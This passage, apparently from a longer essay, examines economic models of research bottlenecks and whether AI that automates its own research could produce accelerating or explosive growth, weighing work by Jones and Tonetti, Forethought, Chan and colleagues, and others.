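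Multiple discovery is good evidence that no single researcher was indispensable, but it does not show that more researchers would have made no difference, because duplicate discoveries can occur even when researchers are in short supply. Suppose ten people work on a problem, each with an independent 10% chance of solving it within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, and the chance that two or more succeed is 26%. Across many such problems, about two-fifths of those solved will have more than one solver, while about a third of all the problems remain unsolved. With twenty people on each problem, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 88%.

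The argument provides even less evidence about the effect of faster thinking. Rivals often reach the same result at about the same time because both have just learned of an earlier result that makes it possible. If everyone thought twice as fast, that earlier result might also have come sooner, and the rivals would still finish together. The people on such lists also tend to have similar training, so the lists cannot show that trained people were plentiful.

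### Babbage's unbuilt engine

Some inventions were built long after their inventors had worked them out. Charles Babbage designed his Difference Engine No. 2 between 1847 and 1849 to calculate and print mathematical tables by repeated addition. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16, for instance, differ by 3, 5 and 7, and those differences grow by 2 each time. A machine can therefore find the next square without multiplying, by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25.

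Babbage never built the engine. The Science Museum in London completed its calculating section in 1991, using parts no more precise than the workshops of his day could make, and it worked. The museum's engineers found and corrected some errors in the drawings, but neither the basic design nor the precision of individual parts had made the engine impossible to build.

Babbage lacked money, a committed customer and a cheap way to make thousands of nearly identical parts. The British government had already spent about £17,000 on his first difference engine, some 34 times Allen's upper estimate of the cost of developing the jenny. Work on it stopped in 1833 after a dispute with the engineer Joseph Clement, and the government later abandoned the project. In 1852 it declined to pay for the new design. The Swedes Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard completed a simpler difference engine in 1853 but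 found very few buyers. The tables that clerks calculated by hand were already good enough for most users.

The museum made the parts with modern equipment, so its success does not show that a Victorian workshop could have made them at a reasonable price. Babbage also could not easily replace Clement, an unusually skilled toolmaker. Still, thinking twice as fast might have saved Babbage a year of design work, but the machine then went unbuilt for more than 140 years.

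One such case cannot show that a lack of money usually held up new ideas. An unfunded invention may leave drawings for historians to find, but there may be no record of cases where investors had money for a better machine and nobody thought of one.

### Research and the rest of the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of the research organisation Epoch AI make a modern version of the argument in their essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that automating research would contribute less to growth than automating work in general. American labour productivity (output per hour of work) grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, which brings the total to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the growth. Around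 half of the growth came from capital deepening, meaning that workers had more equipment and buildings to use. Better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge contributed to the rest.

Research also needs more than abstract reasoning. Erdil and Barnett examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, such as preparing tissue samples and writing papers, and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. They expect experiments and equipment to limit AI research too, but acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of how strongly. They add that better software and laboratory equipment have already automated parts of research without dramatically speeding it up. This could happen whether the bottleneck was equipment or the remaining human work, so it does not favour either view.

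Their figure of a fifth probably understates the role of research, because firms buy more equipment partly when new technology makes it worth buying. In a standard growth model, a 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output per worker by 1% divided by labour's share in production, because part of the extra output pays for more capital. With Erdil and Barnett's figure of 0.6 for labour's share, research's contribution rises from 0.4 points to about 0.67, roughly a third of the growth in labour productivity.

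More fundamentally, research can be a small part of spending and still determine when a technology improves. At 70 shillings each, Britain's 20,070 jennies would have cost about £70,000. Hargreaves's £500 was less than 1% of that, but nobody could buy a jenny until somebody had developed it. A large share of growth can come from building copies of a machine even when the next version depends on a few researchers. The economy-wide figures are therefore weak evidence of what limits a particular feedback loop.

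Abundant researchers might also reduce the need for equipment by designing more informative experiments or cheaper instruments. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett, adds that automated research could improve chip technology as well as software, so the supply of computing power would not stay fixed. Producing better chips would still require building factories, and the reply does not estimate how long that would take.

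Erdil and Barnett accept that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. That is less than they expect from automating the whole economy, but it would exceed the recent growth in American labour productivity of 1.9% a year.

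## The view that removing one bottleneck exposes the next

In the two explanations so far, the limit on progress was either human minds or capital, materials and customers. The limit may also have kept moving. Once better tools had removed one bottleneck, progress would have depended on something the tools had not improved, which might be skilled people in one decade and furnaces in the next. Economists study this possibility with weak-link models, in which any one of many tasks can limit total output, however well the others go.

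### From the O-ring to artificial intelligence

Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models products that have their full value only if every step goes right, so the qualities of the steps multiply. The title refers to a rubber seal in one of the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets. Cold weather stiffened the seal, causing the shuttle to break apart after launch in January 1986. If a rocket has 100 parts that must all work, and each is 99% reliable, it succeeds about 37% of the time. If 99 of the parts are perfect and the last works half the time, the rocket still fails half the time.

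Charles Jones applied the idea to whole economies in 2011. A factory needs electricity, transport and raw materials, and it can't make up for power cuts by buying more lorries. Problems in one industry also spread to others. For example, expensive electricity makes steel expensive, which raises the cost of building power stations.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended the argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which circulated in 2017. They treated automation as machines taking over a growing share of the tasks involved in making goods and finding ideas. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, growth depends on whatever is essential and hard to improve, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. But they found that growth could explode if AI took over every task in both kinds of work.

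### Two tasks and Amdahl's law

Suppose a product requires two equally important tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Output is then

output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

where a and b are the amounts of each task that get done. Both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. A machine that makes the first task 10 times better raises output to 1/0.55, or 1.82. A machine that makes it infinitely better raises output to 2.

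Amdahl's formula gives the same numbers when f is 0.5. Both rules take a harmonic mean, an average in which small values count most. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) uses the same link to Amdahl's law as a guide to how strongly research tasks limit one another.

The match depends on people putting the same effort into each task as before. The gains are larger if people can leave the first task to the machine and help with the second.

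| Improvement in the first task | Output if effort stays where it was | Output if people can move between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.31 |
| Infinite | 2 | 4 |

With an infinitely good machine, everyone works on the second task, so twice as much of it gets done and output reaches 4. Two economists who agree on the elasticity can therefore disagree by a factor of two about the ceiling on output if only one of them assumes that people can change jobs.

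The bottleneck also moves, as it did in the ten-month research project. At first, doubling the output of either task would raise total output by a third. After the tenfold improvement in the first task, if effort isn't reallocated, doubling that task's output adds only 5% to the total, while doubling the second task's output adds 83%.

### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how much this process mattered in the United States. Their March 2026 draft is marked preliminary, and its numbers may change. In their model, a firm does each task with either people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

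To use the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know when machines had taken over each task. They considered hiring research assistants to search the literature, but instead used Deep Research, a tool in OpenAI's ChatGPT that searches for sources and writes reports. For the car industry, they asked it to list 100 essential tasks that existed both in 1950 and today and that people could in principle do. They then asked what percentage of each task machines had performed every ten years from 1957 to 2017. They call this measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check whether the answers are consistent.

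The tool's estimates put the automated share of tasks in American private business as a whole at 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. As they did, the same workforce could concentrate on fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, this alone should have raised labour productivity by about 2.4% a year. The measured rise was 2.3%, which leaves no growth to attribute to people getting better at the tasks they kept. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

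This calculation falls short of measuring Yudkowsky's claim that tools improved while minds did not, partly because it leaves out better schooling, which official productivity figures already count as extra labour. The result also depends heavily on the AI tool's dates for when tasks became automated. If automation happened at half the estimated speed, people could have improved by as much as 1.1% a year, and the machines' minimum advantage would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

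The best-known result comes from a hypothetical history in which machines keep improving but never take over any task that people still did in 1950. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used, actually grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. The economy in this hypothetical history would have lost at least 87% of that growth. The tasks that machines already did in 1950 would have become so cheap that hardly any spending went on them, so making them cheaper still would have achieved almost nothing.

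The 87% figure is based on the assumption that machines would have improved just as quickly if firms could not put them to new uses, but companies would surely have paid for less research into them. The figure also varies with the elasticity, from 57% at 0.1 to 134% at 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. The loss was smaller in individual industries, partly because most of the industry data start in 1987. It was 50% in software and 20% in computer manufacturing, where the remaining human tasks and overall quality improved much faster.

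Jones and Tonetti calculated the 87% by assuming that the weak-link model is true, so the figure cannot test the model. Their separate evidence for a low elasticity is stronger. Computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although firms now use vastly more computing power. This is what should happen if cheap computing cannot replace the other inputs that firms need. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour across the economy also find an elasticity below one. Neither result is strong evidence about research in particular.

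### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward with a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of that output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks.

In the first simulation, automation continues much as it has since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. For about 75 years, the results are almost the same whether machines can eventually do every task or people must always do 3% of them.

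In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It keeps accelerating without limit, so that income in the model becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which is impossible in a real economy. If 3% of tasks always need people, income stays finite and growth eventually drops back towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve.

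The dates only illustrate how the loop works. The second simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about twice the real American rate, so the actual economy has already diverged from it. The estimates are also still changing. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, put the machines' advantage over people at 5 percentage points a year, compared with 3.6 in the March draft. By May, slides by Charles Jones showed growth of 13% in 2040 for the fast case.

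### Weak links in research

Computing is a clear example of a bottleneck moving within research. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices (an operation central to much of statistics) almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

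Other machines took over parts of research before the computer did. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that many of the great inventions since 1870 also automated some of the work of finding ideas, by providing better instruments and equipment. American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Moving bottlenecks would explain this steady growth, but so would ideas becoming harder to find while tools improved, and both may have happened.

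Benjamin Jones applied his version of the model to a laboratory with a fixed budget. He assumed that equipment accounts for a third of research spending, that the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, and that managers can move money to where it is most useful. The table gives the largest possible immediate speed-up if all machines, including existing equipment, become infinitely productive.

| Share of human research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
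|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Machines would therefore have to take over slightly more than half of researchers' current tasks before progress could become ten times faster, however clever the machines were. If AI improved only half of what equipment does today and took over no human tasks, progress could become at most 1.44 times faster. Equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges would then be a bottleneck, as well as the researchers.

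The elasticity of 0.5 has some support. Benjamin Jones cites his 2019 study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about 0.5. The study measured how results varied with the people working on a project, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when machines replace them.

In the last row of the table, research can become 225 times faster while people still do a tenth of their present tasks, even though the model has strong weak-link effects, which people often cite as a reason to expect slow change. That figure is an upper limit on the immediate effect, and Benjamin Jones expects later gains to be smaller if discoveries become harder to make. Still, his model and the simulation of slow change by Jones and Tonetti differ mainly in how much work they assume machines will take over and when.

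### Work that nobody lists as a task

All these calculations treat a job as a list of tasks. In 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questioned that assumption in his version of the argument. He argues that AI takes over whatever work people can specify as a task, while people keep the unspecified work between tasks.

In a laboratory, that work might include noticing that two teams mean different things by the same measurement, or realising halfway through a project that the original question was wrong. People don't write these down as steps because they don't know in advance that they will be necessary. If such work is common, the figure of 81% for automated tasks is too high, since an AI tool asked to list an industry's tasks will leave out those that have no name.

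Radiology may be an example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. Charles Jones points out that ten years later there are more radiologists and they earn more, which he attributes to their doing more than reading scans. Some of that other work, such as advising surgeons, can be named, so the case fits the ordinary weak-link model as well as Narayanan's.

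Narayanan's argument is persuasive for software that needs exact instructions. It is less persuasive for an AI system that can take a vague goal, work out what needs doing and notice when the plan has gone wrong, because such a system would also do the work between tasks. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will keep needing people to divide up its work, and economic data from before such systems existed can't settle that.

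### Objections from faster automation

The forecasts rely on economists' estimates, based on past data, of how strongly tasks limit one another and how quickly machines take them over. Critics doubt that either will stay the same.

An elasticity reflects how people worked when it was measured, and they may later reorganise the work. A travel agency with a faster printer still needed a clerk to post the tickets. Electronic ticketing later removed this weak link by making the posting unnecessary. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects more broadly that AI may change the quantities economists treat as fixed. For instance, it could help scientists combine earlier results and choose better experiments, so that each idea contributes more to the next.

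Coey also points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. In practice, improving a bottleneck earns the most, so inventors have a strong incentive to concentrate on it. He adds that the model has no separate category for digital workers, meaning AI systems that firms could add much faster than they can train people.

These are reasonable criticisms, but the historical data already reflect some of what they describe. Companies reorganised work and looked for ways around bottlenecks throughout the twentieth century, and the 1.7% a year is what they achieved. The objections would change the forecast only if AI made reorganisation and invention faster than before. Coey doesn't estimate how much faster, and concedes that it is far easier to suggest extensions to a model than to build one.

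The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person should arrive around 2030. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour, and the speed of automation matters instead.

The speed of automation matters a great deal. If people do 19% of tasks today and machines take over 1.7% of the remainder each year, people's share will fall to 1% in about 170 years. At 4% a year, roughly the historical pace in computer manufacturing, that would take about 75 years, and at 20% a year it would take 15.

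The evidence for the higher speeds is mixed. Bayesian Investor relies on the rapid growth in the length of computer-based tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that physical work will follow. The post is right that the productivity data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. But it gives little evidence on how quickly manufacturers could build the robots or how soon nurses and electricians would face competition from them. The claim about the elasticity also goes too far. If energy became the weak link, the elasticity would still determine how much a shortage of energy held everything else back, though people would no longer be the bottleneck.

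Jones and Tonetti can answer that their second simulation already includes a sharp break with the past. Every industry in it automates like computer manufacturing, and the explosion still takes about 40 years. They regard their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to fall between them. Charles Jones also offers self-driving cars as a warning about timing, because robot cars completed a desert race run by the American defence research agency DARPA more than 20 years ago, in 2005. One slow case does not show that general-purpose AI will be slow, and calling the fast simulation an extreme assumes what the critics dispute.

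### What it would take to remove the last weak link

The last few tasks matter disproportionately. Charles Jones imagines a chain of 20 links and says that making 17 of them infinitely strong may have only modest effects. The table shows these effects for links of equal importance and an elasticity of 0.3.

| Links made infinitely strong | Output if effort stays where it was | Output if people can move to the remaining links |
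|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2.3 times | 15 times |
| 18 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 19 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 20 | No limit | No limit |

"Modest" fairly describes the middle column, but not the right-hand one. The same gap affects an estimate in Jones and Tonetti's paper that infinitely good machines for half of all work, measured by wages, would raise American output by only 18%. The calculation assumes that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they could do the remaining human jobs equally well, the gain would be nearly 50%, even with no extra equipment for the tasks that machines already did. Many of them could not, at least without retraining, so training time would again partly determine the pace.

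For the gain to be unlimited rather than just large, machines must be able to do every essential task, though not necessarily as well as people. Suppose a person can do a job in one hour, while a machine that costs $10 an hour needs 20 hours, for a total of $200. At a wage of $50 an hour, the firm hires the person. But as machines take over everything else, the people who do the last jobs become scarce and their pay rises. Once it passes $200 an hour, the firm will choose the machine. So the explosion requires only that machines can do the last task at some finite cost. If they can't, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people improve.

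Some tasks may fail that test because customers want a person. Playing the horn quintet in Baumol's example is one, and Jones and Tonetti mention professional sport and running a kindergarten class. Such work holds back the rest of the economy only if people will not accept more of other things in its place. Other limits do not involve labour. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt.

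Machines that could do everything involved in designing and testing their successors would remove people from the technology's feedback loop, even if other work, such as teaching kindergarten, still needed them. Jones and Tonetti cannot examine that case, because research in their model uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy and is automated at the same pace. Their forecasts of slow change therefore apply to AI that spreads through all kinds of work together, and provide little evidence about AI that takes over its own development first.

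## The view that AI able to replace researchers removes the human bottleneck

The best-known argument that AI would differ from earlier tools comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every kind of intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, this machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

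The argument is incomplete, because a better designer can still take longer over the next design. Suppose each generation of machines thinks twice as fast as the last, and the first design takes a year. If every design needs the same amount of thought, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Yudkowsky's scenario of engineers whose minds run on the chips they design has this pattern. But if each design needs three times as much thought as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third takes 27. Cunningham and colleagues make the same criticism of Good, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the loop depends on another input that doesn't grow.

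### Substitutes and tools

A machine that can replace researchers still differs from a better tool, because only full automation removes the human limit. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share f of the work in a research project instant, the project becomes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If a project has 100 equally long steps, automating 90 of them makes it 10 times as fast, and automating nine more makes it 100 times as fast. Once all the steps are automated, the pace depends on computing power, experiments and anything else that takes time.

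AI also makes it faster to add researchers. In Kremer's population model, each additional person takes decades to raise and educate, whereas a company with one AI researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow. More efficient software lets the same chips run more copies.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how many human researchers such AI might equal. They put OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading AI companies employ thousands.

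The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models, which may not be true at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers AI that needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand experts. Costs would fall as software improved, but the first fully automated laboratory might be no more productive than a human one.

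### How fast ideas get harder to find

Forethought's model supplies the step missing from Good's argument. It assumes that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of chips stays fixed. In the simplest version, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

What happens next depends on how many papers each later doubling takes. If the second takes six, two AIs need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. If instead the second doubling takes only three papers and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Because the workforce doubles each time, progress accelerates only if each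 doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

Forethought summarises this race with a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles. For efficiency to double once, total research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Twice as many AIs share the work, which halves the time:

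time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts with a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Efficiency gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.3 months | 17.0 months | 14 times |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 32 times |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 113 times |
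| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6.0 months | No limit after 41 months |

An r above one means self-sustaining acceleration, but not necessarily a sudden one. At 1.2, the formula takes about nine years to reach infinity.

Whatever the value of r, replacing researchers could also cause a one-off jump in speed, even if progress later slows. Forethought estimates that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guesses that a much larger automated workforce might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about 30-fold in ten months, then improve much more slowly. Forethought thinks this gain may be similar to the yearly improvement in AI today from software, chips and spending combined.

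### What the estimates of r are worth

Researchers can estimate r before AI replaces anyone, by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of the human workforce that produced them. Forethought collected these central estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best mix under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
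| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (testing whether logical conditions are compatible) | 3.5 |

The range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

Forethought also made a rough estimate for algorithms in general. Their efficiency improved by about 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. But most programmers don't invent algorithms. If the number of people who do had grown by 14% a year, r would be 2, and at 28% it would be 1.

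Forethought then adjusted the estimates by judgement. It thought improvements made after a model's main training might raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities might do the same. Its best guess was about 1 to 4, which it reduced to about 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing every year, which would not happen with a fixed number of chips. The final range does not settle whether progress would accelerate.

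Computer hardware scores much higher on the same measure. Forethought cites Davidson's estimates of about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though these may be too high. Jones's data on transistors imply an r of about 5, because each doubling took only about 15% more research effort than the last. Research effort grew just enough to keep the pace steady. If each doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip engineers, progress would have accelerated rapidly.

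This is some of the best evidence that replacing researchers would change how a feedback loop behaves. Ideas for improving chips were getting harder to find, but slowly enough that progress could have accelerated. However, each better chip did not produce a matching increase in research effort. The comparison leaves out the time it takes to build a factory, and it makes the generous assumption that doubling the number of transistors doubles the amount of useful thought.

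### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates for three areas of AI research, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models, the most relevant area, lies entirely above one (1.07 to 3.21). The widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Chan and colleagues use the average of the central estimates to calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume that no other bottleneck appears.

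The estimate of a year and a half depends on a questionable value for λ, the exponent on the number of researchers in Jones's idea production function. This exponent is below one when researchers duplicate each other's work, but Chan and colleagues use an average of 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much progress. With the same r but a λ of 1, as in Forethought's formula, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17. With a λ of 0.5, it would take 44 months. The acceleration would still happen, but governments and companies would have more than twice as long to respond.

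The data also have problems, many of which Chan and colleagues acknowledge. The estimates count people who published papers in a field as its research workforce. They miss people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, which biases r if the two groups grew at different rates. They also measure the computing power needed to train a model, although the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to use the model afterwards. Rising computing power may have made some of the improvements possible, so estimates of r could be too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low.

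### Acceleration before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do some of the research. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates on its own if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

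Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. The return to research corresponds to r. If a 10% improvement in algorithms makes AI capable enough to add 6% to research effort, and this eventually improves algorithms by another 6%, the product is 0.6. The product resembles Yudkowsky's k, except that when it is below one, progress slows but doesn't stop, because human researchers keep working.

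Full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet this condition. AI could push the product above one while people still do some of the tasks, if it helps them enough, but the product could stay below one even after AI replaces everyone if the difficulty of finding ideas rises fast enough.

To see how close current AI is to a self-sustaining loop, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research one. From the relationship between computing power and scores, they inferred that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must roughly double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude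 Opus 4.8 differ by one point.

The observed productivity gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about what a 9% gain per point compounds to over 16 points. At 15% a point, the gain would have been roughly tenfold.

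Nobody measured the 9% directly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that is only 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would have to become roughly three and a half to seven times stronger. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs inputs such as computing power for experiments.

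Other assumptions make the gap smaller. The 9% is an average, and recent gains may be larger than earlier ones. If the first eight points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the recent gain was about 13% a point. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average.

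Their conclusion that AI has not yet reached self-sustaining acceleration is therefore reasonable, but a better measurement of algorithmic progress could reverse it. The conclusion fits the surveys of uplift, which mostly point to a weak feedback loop. AI companies have much of the data that would help, including how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI.

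Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress might accelerate at first, but even reducing that process's computing needs to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could become much better at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. The loop would then accelerate with relatively little effect on the rest of the economy.

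### Adding chips and money to the loop

Forethought's assumption of a fixed number of chips simplifies the problem, but AI could also improve chip design and earn money to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such effects by linking several fields of research to each other and to the economy that funds them.

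Connections between fields matter because two fields can sustain acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7% and hardware research by 0.4%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware research by 0.7% and software research by 0.4%. Neither field can sustain acceleration alone, because each speeds up its own research by less than 1%. But when both improve by 1%, research in each speeds up by 1.1%, so growth in both accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues describe a general test that uses a table of all these effects. The table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of its loops, must be greater than one, and in this example it is 1.1.

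Chan and colleagues also report the paper's finding that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. They add that there are no data on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow progress. Wider loops, which include hardware as well as software, make acceleration easier to achieve but probably slower, because a company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

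### A human share that keeps shrinking

In Forethought's model, people are no longer involved in the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* considers the opposite case, where they always remain partly involved. It first objects to models that treat research as a single quantity, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Large numbers of mediocre AI researchers might be no better a replacement than the students.

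The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. As AI improves, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. These tasks put a ceiling on research, which rises as their share falls. With the paper's central elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

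Progress accelerates only if AI efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. The paper calculates a version of r for each, and both must be above one. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people still hold up research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks, and the total supply of researchers doesn't grow.

The paper estimates AI capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR found that the horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, the paper infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people, which leaves about 40% after one doubling, 16% after two and 6% after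 three.

The resulting r is 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency. On these estimates, the range of tasks that AI can do is less of a constraint than the cost of running it. The efficiency figure is too close to one to be conclusive. It is based on efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff growing about 2.4-fold. If efficiency had grown 2.2-fold a year instead, r would be about 0.92. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten between sources.

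In 200,000 runs of the paper's model, with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases, only the capability condition in 37%, and only the efficiency condition in 7%. According to the paper, the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect one reading of weak data and the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

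The capability result of 3.45 is less secure than it looks, because it relies on a task's length as a measure of how hard the task is to automate. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to decide that a project is not worth pursuing, but AI might learn to do that long after it can complete week-long software tasks. The model also assumes that the human share of tasks keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate. If that share stopped shrinking at 3%, research would eventually reach a ceiling. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the ceiling would be about 8,000 times what the same people could do alone, compared with 33 times if the tasks could not substitute for each other at all. A very large explosion in research might therefore still be possible even if a few tasks always required humans.

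### Stretching a model of slow growth

A broader objection is that all these models extend a relationship from ordinary economic growth to conditions nobody has observed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year. In their own projection, the automated workforce grows more than 300-fold in about a year and a half, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

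The difference in speed matters because growth over decades leaves time for results to build on one another. A researcher who joins a field in its fiftieth year can use fifty years of experiments. If the same number of researchers all start at once, many of their best projects will depend on results that nobody has yet. Chan and colleagues note that the formulas allow infinite labour to produce infinite progress in finite time, which is impossible when people or machines must solve some problems in order.

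They also argue, without relying on the formulas, that progress would probably slow dramatically if today's AI researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower, so having far more of them, or much faster ones, could speed it up a great deal. The argument is persuasive about speed, because faster researchers finish a sequence of steps sooner. It is weaker about numbers, because losing most researchers could slow progress dramatically even if adding more would not speed it up proportionally.

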